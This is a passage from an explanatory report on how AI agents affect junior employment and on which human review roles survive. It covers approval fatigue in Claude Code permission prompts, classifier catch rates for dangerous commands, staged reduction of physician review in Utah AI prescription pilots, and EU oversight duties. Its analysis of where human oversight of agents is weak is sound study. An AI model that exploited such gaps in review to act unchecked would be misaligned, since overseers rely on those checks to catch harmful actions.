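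That would be a strong argument if the classification were reliable, but some of the jobs it counts as free of remote work probably aren't. The highly exposed jobs that Dingel and Neiman's method puts in this group include bank tellers, receptionists, file clerks and bookkeepers. Tellers need to be at the branch, but bookkeepers do much the same work as the accounts clerk who handles disputed invoices, and many bookkeepers now work from home.

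Adjusting for education halves the gap, from 18 points to 9, and there are two reasonable explanations. Occupations with many graduates may have suffered for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the disruption of schools and universities during the pandemic, in which case 9 points is the better estimate. Or graduates may be more exposed to AI because language models are best at the written, standardised knowledge that people learn in college. Adjusting for education would then remove some of AI's effect. Exposed occupations also lost young workers in fields where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, which supports the second explanation.

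With all three adjustments, the estimated gap is 8 points, with a margin of error from a gap of about 19 points to a gain of about 3. That range includes both no effect and the whole unadjusted gap. So it is fair to say that the gap remains after adjusting for remote work, but the payroll data cannot show that it remains after all three adjustments.

### Why the studies disagree

The Stanford gap is based on the number of young people in work, while Lambert and Schindler measure juniors as a share of hires, and either can change without the other. Suppose a firm hires 40 juniors and 60 seniors one year, then 40 juniors and 100 seniors the next, because remote work lets it recruit experienced people from further away. The junior share falls from 40% to 29%, though the firm hired just as many juniors. Suppose also that a hotel group used to hire ten receptionists a year, six of them juniors,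 and now hires five, three of them juniors. The junior share is still 60%, but there are half as many openings. A measure based on shares will tend to pick up changes in the mix of hires, which remote work plausibly causes, and miss some of the fall in hiring that automation would cause.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could on the payroll data, using the junior share of new hires. AI exposure still predicted a decline in that share after they adjusted for remote work, so the studies' different outcome measures don't fully explain why their results differ. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to differences in the data.

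They also defined juniors by age, because the payroll records lack Revelio's seniority levels. Revelio bases those levels on job titles and work histories, so its juniors may exclude a 24-year-old whose title suggests more responsibility and include a 45-year-old starting a new career. Revelio's online profiles also cover office workers better than manual workers, though it tries to correct for that. ADP's sample leans towards larger firms and exposed occupations, and keeping only firms that survived throughout leaves out start-ups.

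A government survey gives some reason to doubt that the payroll gap applies to the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 points in ADP's payroll records but 2 points in the American Community Survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. Working from home is most common in those sectors, so even this agreement doesn't favour AI over remote work as the explanation.

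The most recent study favours remote work as the explanation. In *AI, work from home, and the young-graduate job market*, Tedeschi (2026), who writes for the payments company Stripe, compared employment rates of graduates aged 22 to 26 with those of mid-career workers, occupation by occupation, from 2023 to the latest 12 months. He found a strong effect of remote work and a weaker effect of AI. Young graduates' employment peaked in 2023, so some later decline was likely, but that alone would not make the effect of remote work look larger than that of AI.

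| Study | Data | Outcome | Latest data | Which cause looks stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US payrolls | Employment of 22–25-year-olds | June 2026 | AI, with education unresolved |
| Lambert and Schindler | Online profiles and job advertisements in four countries | Junior share of hires and advertisements | 2025 | Remote work |
| Emanuel and colleagues | US household survey, plus one retailer | Unemployment of graduates under 29 | 2024 for the 64% estimate | Remote work |
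| Tedeschi | US household survey | Young graduates' employment relative to mid-career workers | Autumn 2026 | Remote work |

Three of the four studies point to remote work, but two of those three use the same household survey, so they aren't fully independent evidence. Other research that Tedeschi summarises is just as divided. Tucker, at the Census Bureau, found that hiring of people aged 22 to 24 fell sharply in the most AI-exposed industries after late 2022. A study of Finland found no systematic displacement of young workers by AI up to September 2025.

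Some of the weakness in young people's employment may have little to do with AI or remote work. Since December 2019, employment has fallen slightly more among young Americans without a degree than among young graduates, although those without a degree are less likely to have jobs exposed to AI or to work from home. Tedeschi suggests that firms have cut back on both hiring and firing, which hurts anyone looking for a first job.

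### The timing suits neither cause perfectly

Young workers' employment in the jobs most exposed to AI began to fall before ChatGPT. Relative to the least exposed fifth of jobs, their employment in the most exposed fifth rose to about 13 points above its 2018–19 level by mid-2020, then fell about 30 points by June 2026. The first 13 points of that fall had undone the pandemic boom by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and the other 17 came afterwards. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that a return to normal would have stopped at the 2018–19 level.

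The first part of the later fall still came too early for AI to have caused it, since few firms used AI in 2023. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the same economists adjusted for anything that affected a whole firm in a given month. With this adjustment, the decline became significant only in 2024, and they attribute the earlier falls at least partly to other causes. They have since warned that these within-firm estimates change noticeably when they process the data differently.

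Remote work seems to have come too early to explain the fall, because it peaked in 2020 and junior hiring turned down in late 2022. Lambert and Schindler suggest that the delay arose because employers first treated working from home as an emergency and changed their recruitment once it looked permanent. Emanuel and colleagues found an unemployment gap that opened in 2020 and stayed open, which fits the remote work explanation better.

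The steady widening of the payroll gap also doesn't show that its cause is still growing, because a single change in hiring in 2022 or 2023, whatever caused it, would produce a gap that kept growing until about 2027. For example, if people enter these jobs at 22 and count as young for four years, a permanent 20% cut in intake at the start of 2023 would make the young group 5% smaller after one year, when a quarter of it would come from the smaller intake. The group would be 10% smaller after two years and about 17% smaller after three and a half.

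Most of this evidence also predates the wide use of agents. The estimate that remote work explains 64% of the rise in unemployment uses data to 2024, before Claude Code existed. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, when agents handled only a small share of AI traffic on OpenRouter. Only the payroll records and Tedeschi's survey data reach well into 2026. The payroll gap took 32 months to reach 15%, then grew by 4 points in the next 11 months, which is a slower rate, so there is no sign yet that agents have sped it up. They may still have had an effect, because hiring decisions take time to show in total employment.

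Employment of slightly older workers, aged 26 to 30, fell 2.1% in highly exposed jobs in the year to July 2026 and rose 1.8% in the least exposed, according to ADP Research. This fits Deming's expectation that AI will affect the most junior staff first, then more senior staff. But people who were 22 to 25 in 2022 are now 26 to 29, so some of the fall could be because fewer of them were hired in earlier years.

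### People who already worked remotely

None of these studies directly follows individuals who work from home, but a Gallup survey of Americans who had been laid off and were still out of work gives some evidence about them. The Jerusalem Post's *Working from home?*, published in July 2026, reported that 25% of this group had been fully remote in their last job, while 13% of people in work were fully remote. Fully remote workers were therefore a little over twice as likely as everyone else to be in the laid-off group.

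Hybrid workers were not over-represented, and neither were office workers who could have done their jobs at home. If the type of task were the whole explanation, both groups should have been over-represented too, because much of their work is similar to that of fully remote workers. The pattern fits the suggestion that managers find it easier to cut people they seldom meet. But fully remote jobs are also more repetitive on average. The survey also included only people who had not yet found new work, so it would overstate fully remote workers' risk of a layoff if they held out longer for another remote job.

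Only 1% of the people laid off named AI or automation as the main reason. Most mentioned reorganisations, budget cuts, market conditions or the closure of an operation. Employees may not know why their job was cut, and a company can reorganise to make use of AI. Still, the low figure suggests that agents directly replaced few of these people. It is less relevant to junior hiring because it excludes graduates who were never hired.

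Freelancers on platforms such as Upwork should be the first to be affected by AI agents, since they nearly always work remotely and clients already pay them by the task. Demand for freelancers could also help separate the effects of AI from those of remote work. Remote work can make on-the-job training harder, but clients seldom train freelancers, so this can't explain a fall in demand for them. A fall would point to AI or to more competition among freelancers.

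There is little evidence so far on how freelancers have fared since AI agents arrived. Latif (2026), in *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, scored the tasks in four kinds of online freelancing: writing, virtual assistance, transcription, and web and software development. Latif's model predicts that AI will greatly change how people work in all four. The predicted harm to their livelihoods is smaller and varies by occupation, partly because AI also saves freelancers time on unpaid tasks.

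Latif then surveyed 52 freelancers in Nairobi and interviewed 20 of them. They said AI had changed how they did their tasks and competition was getting tougher, though some felt safer because they had learned new skills or used AI strategically. Competition could intensify even if clients posted as many jobs as before. Latif cites earlier research, for example, in which freelance writers began bidding for programming work because ChatGPT made coding easier. A sample of 52 people in one city can't show whether demand has fallen. To find out, researchers would need the platforms' records of jobs and pay since agents became common. Ideally, they would compare work that agents finish well, such as web development, with work that agents still mostly fail at, such as 3D design.

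## Which human review and oversight roles remain?

A client who replaces a freelancer with an agent becomes responsible for making sure the work is right, which used to be the freelancer's job. Human review means that a person checks an agent's output or approves its action, before or after it takes effect. Human oversight also includes monitoring the agent, stepping in, stopping it and answering for what it does. Beane advised remote workers to learn to supervise software agents, but that advice is good only while people do the supervising. Much of this supervision happens on a screen and in writing, like the work that agents are already taking over.

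The disputed invoice for 120 chairs can involve six different roles, and some are much easier to hand over than others.

| Role | Example | Remote and in writing? | Open to handover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving an action beforehand | A clerk approves the $5,000 payment | Yes | Yes, and coding tools already do it |
| Sampling afterwards | An accountant checks 50 of last month's payments | Yes | Largely |
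| Handling exceptions | The buyer finds out why the last boxes never came | Partly, since it may take a phone call | Only where the answer is on file |
| Accepting the finished work | The finance manager decides whether the month's accounts are ready | Usually | Depends on how hard the work is to check |
| Signing with legal responsibility | A director signs the annual accounts | Yes | Not while the law wants a person |
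| Checking in person | Somebody walks to the loading bay and looks at the chairs | No | Only with cameras or robots |

People can approve work, check samples of it, accept it and sign off on it from anywhere. If remote, written work goes to agents early, most of these review roles should go to agents after the work they supervise.

### How good an agent must be before delegation pays

Suppose a job takes a person t hours, reviewing the agent's version takes v hours, and the agent succeeds with probability s. If the agent fails, the person does the job from scratch. On average,

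Human time = v + (1 − s)t

Delegation saves time only if this is less than t, which simplifies to s > v/t. For a ten-hour job with an hour of review, the agent has to succeed more than 10% of the time. The first three success rates in the table are the best scores on the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, mid-2026 and autumn 2026, and the last two are hypothetical.

| Success rate | Human time for a ten-hour job | Share of that time spent reviewing |
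|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 10.75 hours | 9% |
| 15.8% | 9.42 hours | 11% |
| 21.25% | 8.88 hours | 11% |
| 90% | 2 hours | 50% |
| 99% | 1.1 hours | 91% |

Delegating such a job to the best agent available would have wasted 45 minutes in 2025 and saved about 35 minutes by mid-2026. The time needed for review matters as much as the agent's ability. If a test can check the result in ten minutes, the break-even rate falls to 1.7%, and even the 2025 agent saves a little time. If somebody has to spend three hours opening 3D files, the rate rises to 30%, which no agent has reached on the index. Quick checks are one reason programmers could use unreliable agents so early.

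The formula leaves out the agent's cost. Professionals in the index earned about $22 an hour, so 35 minutes of their time is worth about $13, and an agent that used a tenth of its $150 budget, or $15, would cost more than it saved. The formula also leaves out the option of repairing a failed attempt instead of starting again, which would make delegation look better.

The most serious omission is errors that the reviewer misses. If the agent succeeds 15.8% of the time and a hurried reviewer catches only four out of five failures, average human time falls from 9.42 hours to 7.74 because the reviewer redoes fewer jobs. But 17% of jobs are then delivered with errors. If fixing each of these later takes more than ten hours, the hurried reviewer uses more staff time overall than a careful one. A manager who looks only at hours per job will still see the hurried reviewer as more productive.

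### People approve almost everything

Claude Code used to ask for permission by default before each action. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless.

In a controlled coding study that Anthropic paid for, 1,053 professional testers each received a clearly dangerous command in place of one permission request partway through a session. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after answering 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated classifier, which reads each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

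Testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the software let through. Adding human approval of every command to the software check would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89% to 89.6%. The people and the software seem to have had trouble with the same commands, so the human check was a poor backup.

Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the software. The testers also worked in an artificial environment and had less to lose than developers working on their own code. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The developer Simon Willison accepts that constant requests tire people into clicking "OK", but points out that the software still misses 11% of the dangerous commands.

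A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already started with permission requests switched off. In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Of the six roles, approving single actions is therefore the one people have handed over most, at least in coding.

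People who stop approving each step may still supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to users moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which would produce more interruptions even if they paid no closer attention.

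The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Similarly, a buyer might tell the accounts agent that the warehouse refused the chairs. People are most useful here because they have information that the agent lacks and that a classifier reading only the command can't supply.

The same study examined almost a million tool calls by agents built on Anthropic's models. About 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Asking for approval only before irreversible actions would interrupt people about once in every 125 actions, often enough to be useful but too rarely to wear them out. But software would have to decide which actions are irreversible. Claude also made the study's classifications, and Anthropic could not see whether a customer's staff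 checked the work later.

### Reviewing plans and finished work

People review larger decisions more closely. Claude Code users approved 97% of single actions but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. Users can check a plan's handful of choices against what they wanted, while a single command is one of dozens and may mean little by itself.

Companies are moving review to the end of the work. Adobe's agents build and check web pages on their own, and its engineers receive finished pull requests. Nuro, a self-driving company, runs research agents overnight and has their results by morning.

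Review can become the bottleneck when agents write the code. Suppose a feature takes an engineer eight hours to write and two to review, so they finish four in a 40-hour week. If an agent writes the code, the engineer can finish 20 by spending the whole week on review. After that, a better or faster agent won't increase output unless reviews get shorter. Anthropic reports that users of the automated check in business accounts ship about 25% more pull requests. If each takes as long to review as before, a team that spent 20 hours a week on reviews now needs 25. But keen users may have shipped more anyway, and the figure doesn't measure how long finished code waits for review. The case for a bottleneck in code review rests mostly on this arithmetic and on the finding that freelancers who gave AI a whole task lost time checking and debugging its work.

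Software has been much worse at judging whether finished work is acceptable than at stopping dangerous commands. On the Remote Labor Index, the automated judge passed far more projects than human evaluators did. A dangerous command can usually be recognized from its text, but someone has to open the 3D file to see that a bathroom is fake.

The people in the two cases also had different jobs. The index's evaluators only had to judge projects, and three of them looked at each one. The testers were trying to code when a request interrupted them. Human review may work quite well as someone's main task but badly as an interruption to other work. If so, a company that wants real review has to set aside working hours for it, which reduces the time it saves by delegating.

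### Acne prescriptions that fewer doctors check

An official agreement in Utah reduces human review of AI prescriptions in stages, which Lund (2026) lists in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported in October that the state would let an AI from Nolla Health write initial prescriptions for acne. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and the software produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes.

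| Stage | Patients | What physicians check | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every escalation or side effect | None given |

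To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the software and the physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

These conditions are sensible, but the numbers are small. If the software seriously harmed one patient in 100, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no harm among the first 100 patients. Monthly sampling has a similar limit. If ten prescriptions out of 1,000 were wrong, a 10% sample would miss all ten about a third of the time. Sampling is a good way to measure how often the software errs, but it is unlikely to catch a particular error.

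The state limits the damage in other ways. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the software may prescribe only creams and other skin treatments, and must block or refer to a physician anyone who is under 18, pregnant or severely affected. A serious adverse event returns the whole system to full human review. Patients can ask for a physician at any time, and the state writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by referring fewer cases. Physicians therefore continue to handle exceptions at every stage.

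The reviewing physicians work from the same answers and pictures as the software, so their work is also remote and written. A dermatologist in a clinic would examine the patient's skin in person. Once a phone scan turns that examination into data, software can prescribe and, in principle, do the review too. This is a good example of Deming's argument that making a task remote prepares it for an agent, although here the company designed the remote version with the agent in mind.

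The company also has a financial reason to reduce review, because the business makes little sense at its discounted starting price of $4.99 a month unless most of the review goes away. If a physician costs $150 an hour and reads a case in two minutes, having two physicians review every case costs $10 per prescription. Having one physician review a tenth of the cases costs 50 cents per prescription on average.

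Utah's older pilot has moved more slowly. Doctronic's software renews prescriptions that a physician has already written. In the pilot's first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small, and the physicians worked for Doctronic. When these results came out in May 2026, physicians were still reviewing every renewal.

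In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that the board wanted the pilot stopped. The state has since tightened the conditions for lighter review. Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total, but now needs 250 in each group of medicines. Professional bodies can evidently slow the loss of human review, even when the company is ready to proceed.

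Physicians keep signing prescriptions after they stop reviewing them. In both pilots, every prescription goes out under the licence of a physician, who is legally the prescriber. Drug Topics (2026) reported that in the later phases of Doctronic's pilot the AI will decide alone while a physician's name stays on the prescription, and that the company accepts liability. Normally the doctor who signs is responsible. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not settled whether the company behind the AI would be too, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

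By the third stage of the acne pilot, a physician will be accountable for prescriptions even though nine in ten of them will have gone unread. The physician's signature still gives an injured patient someone to hold responsible and gives the physician a reason to insist on good sampling. But a signature doesn't help find mistakes in prescriptions that nobody reads, and one physician can sign for a great many patients.

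### The European duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. The requirement would not normally cover an agent that pays invoices.

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires the employer or other organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

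Neither article requires a person to approve every decision. The oversight measures have to be in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, which could allow something like Utah's third stage. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can exempt the police and border authorities from this rule.

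The EU postponed the duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog. It made the change in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing technical standards and national authorities that were not ready in time.

Article 14 also requires makers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness may not be enough, since most testers in Anthropic's study approved the dangerous command even though they knew they were being evaluated. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German institute ZEW, warned in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying once somebody is looking over the system.

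The oversight duty guarantees that a role exists, but it does not specify how many people fill it or where they work. An overseer could work from home with a screen and a stop button.

### What workers want to keep

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 workers in 104 occupations which of their tasks they would like an agent to do. They also had 52 AI specialists rate what agents could do. They collected their database, WORKBank, between January and May 2025, and it covers 844 tasks that people do on a computer.

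Workers were positive about automating 46.1% of the tasks, even after thinking about job loss and how much they enjoyed the work. The most common reason for favourable answers, given in 69% of them, was to free time for more valuable work. Average ratings were rarely strong in either direction, with only 7% of tasks scoring 4 or more on a scale from 1 to 5, and 6% scoring 2 or less.

Shao and colleagues also rated human involvement on a five-level Human Agency Scale:

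- H1: the agent does the task alone.
- H2: the agent needs a little human input to do its best.
- H3: the person and the agent are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the agent needs human input to finish.
- H5: the agent can't work without continuous human involvement.

In 45.2% of occupations, workers chose equal partnership more often than any other level, and workers generally leaned towards more involvement. But the question asked how much collaboration would be needed to complete the task effectively, so a worker who doubted the AI of early 2025 would also choose a high level. Distrust of AI's accuracy was the most common worry among people who felt negative about using it at work. Some of the demand for partnership may fade as agents improve.

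A partner also does a different job from a reviewer. An equal partner on a market report might choose the questions, call two customers and argue about the conclusion, while a reviewer only approves or rejects the finished report. If workers mainly want to get rid of repetitive tasks, spending the day approving an agent's output could be a poor replacement, and nothing in the survey suggests that people would welcome it.

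### Is review lasting work or the next task to go?

People who expect human review to last often start from the work of Catalini and colleagues, who contrast the falling cost of automation with the human time that checking takes. As agents produce more, checking should become the scarce and valuable part of the work, so more people would do it. Laws that require human review support this view, as does how often developers interrupt agents to tell them something the agents couldn't have known.

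The opposing view is that agents can take over verification too, because it is digital, mostly written and often repetitive, like the work being checked. Companies also have an incentive to cut review. Under the delegation formula, review takes up 91% of the remaining human time at a 99% success rate, so it is the only large saving left. If a company checks one job in ten, human time for a ten-hour job falls from 1.1 hours to about 7 minutes, but nine jobs in every thousand go out with undetected errors. That risk is easier to accept for routine emails than for a cancer drug.

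Reviewers also help to replace themselves, because each correction they make is an example of what the agent should have done. Bosworth wanted Meta's agents to learn from such corrections, and every disagreement that a Utah physician records could be useful in the same way.

Whether a human review role remains depends largely on whether the reviewer knows anything that isn't in the files. A physician who checks a questionnaire and five photographs has the same information as the software and can add only judgment, which software can learn to imitate. A buyer who heard at lunch about the cracked chair legs has information the agent lacks, and a better model won't supply it. Companies could write more of that information down, as Deming thinks they did during the pandemic, which would shrink the buyer's advantage.

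The two sides also disagree about how soon software will be able to judge finished work. The automated judge's failure on the Remote Labor Index suggests that human reviewers are still needed for now. But if judging a project takes the same skills as doing it, as the Center for AI Safety thinks, an agent that learns to build a proper 3D bathroom will probably also learn to recognise a fake one. People would then stay better at judging such work only about as long as they stay better at producing it. An agent and a judge built on the same model might still share blind spots, so there is good reason to have people check a sample of the work even after the judge appears to score better than a person on average.

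On present evidence, those sceptical that human review roles will last are right about approving single actions, and probably about routine sampling. The other side has the better case on exceptions and legal responsibility, but neither needs many people. If exceptions are 5% of the cases in a queue and each takes three times as long as the average case, a team of 100 shrinks to 15. Review can therefore last as a role without providing work for the other 85.

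### Where future reviewers would come from

Checking an expert's work usually takes an expert, and people become experts by doing the simpler work that agents now do. Garicano and Rayo's model shows why employers may not fix this on their own, because in it juniors repay their training with routine work. Novices can't afford to pay in cash, and a firm that taught them everything at once would risk their leaving before they had repaid it. So the firm teaches gradually and recovers the cost as it goes.

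Suppose a firm pays a junior $60,000 a year for routine work worth $75,000, and training the junior takes $40,000 of senior staff's time over three years. The firm earns $45,000 from the junior's work over that period, or $5,000 after training costs. If an agent does a fifth of the work at almost no cost, the junior's remaining work is worth $60,000 a year, and the firm loses the $40,000 it spent on training. To break even, it would have to cut the junior's pay to about $46,700. If the agent does half the work, pay would have to fall to about $24,200, which few graduates could live on.

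A junior might accept lower pay if AI made experts more valuable, since the reward for finishing the training would be larger. That works only for people who can borrow or whose families can support them. And if agents later do the expert's work too, the reward disappears and there is less reason to train.

If each firm makes the sensible decision to stop training juniors, the whole profession could therefore run short of people who can judge the work. A bank that stops training analysts in 2026 saves money at once and can hire experienced staff from other firms for years. The shortage would appear only when the people who learned before agents arrived begin to retire. The fall in junior hiring since late 2022 is consistent with the early years of such a shortage, though remote work may explain much of it.

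How much this matters depends on how long people will be needed to review the work, which is disputed. If software takes over the checking within a few years, the lack of new reviewers would mainly hurt the people who never got those jobs. If people have to keep doing the review for decades, someone other than the employer, such as universities or governments, may have to pay for the training.

Juniors might also learn by reviewing agents' work, which would be cheaper than the old apprenticeship. But the approval data are discouraging, because people who click through a long series of requests soon stop reading them. A trainee would probably learn more by settling some invoices alone and then comparing the results with the agent's, though the firm would be paying for work it no longer needs.
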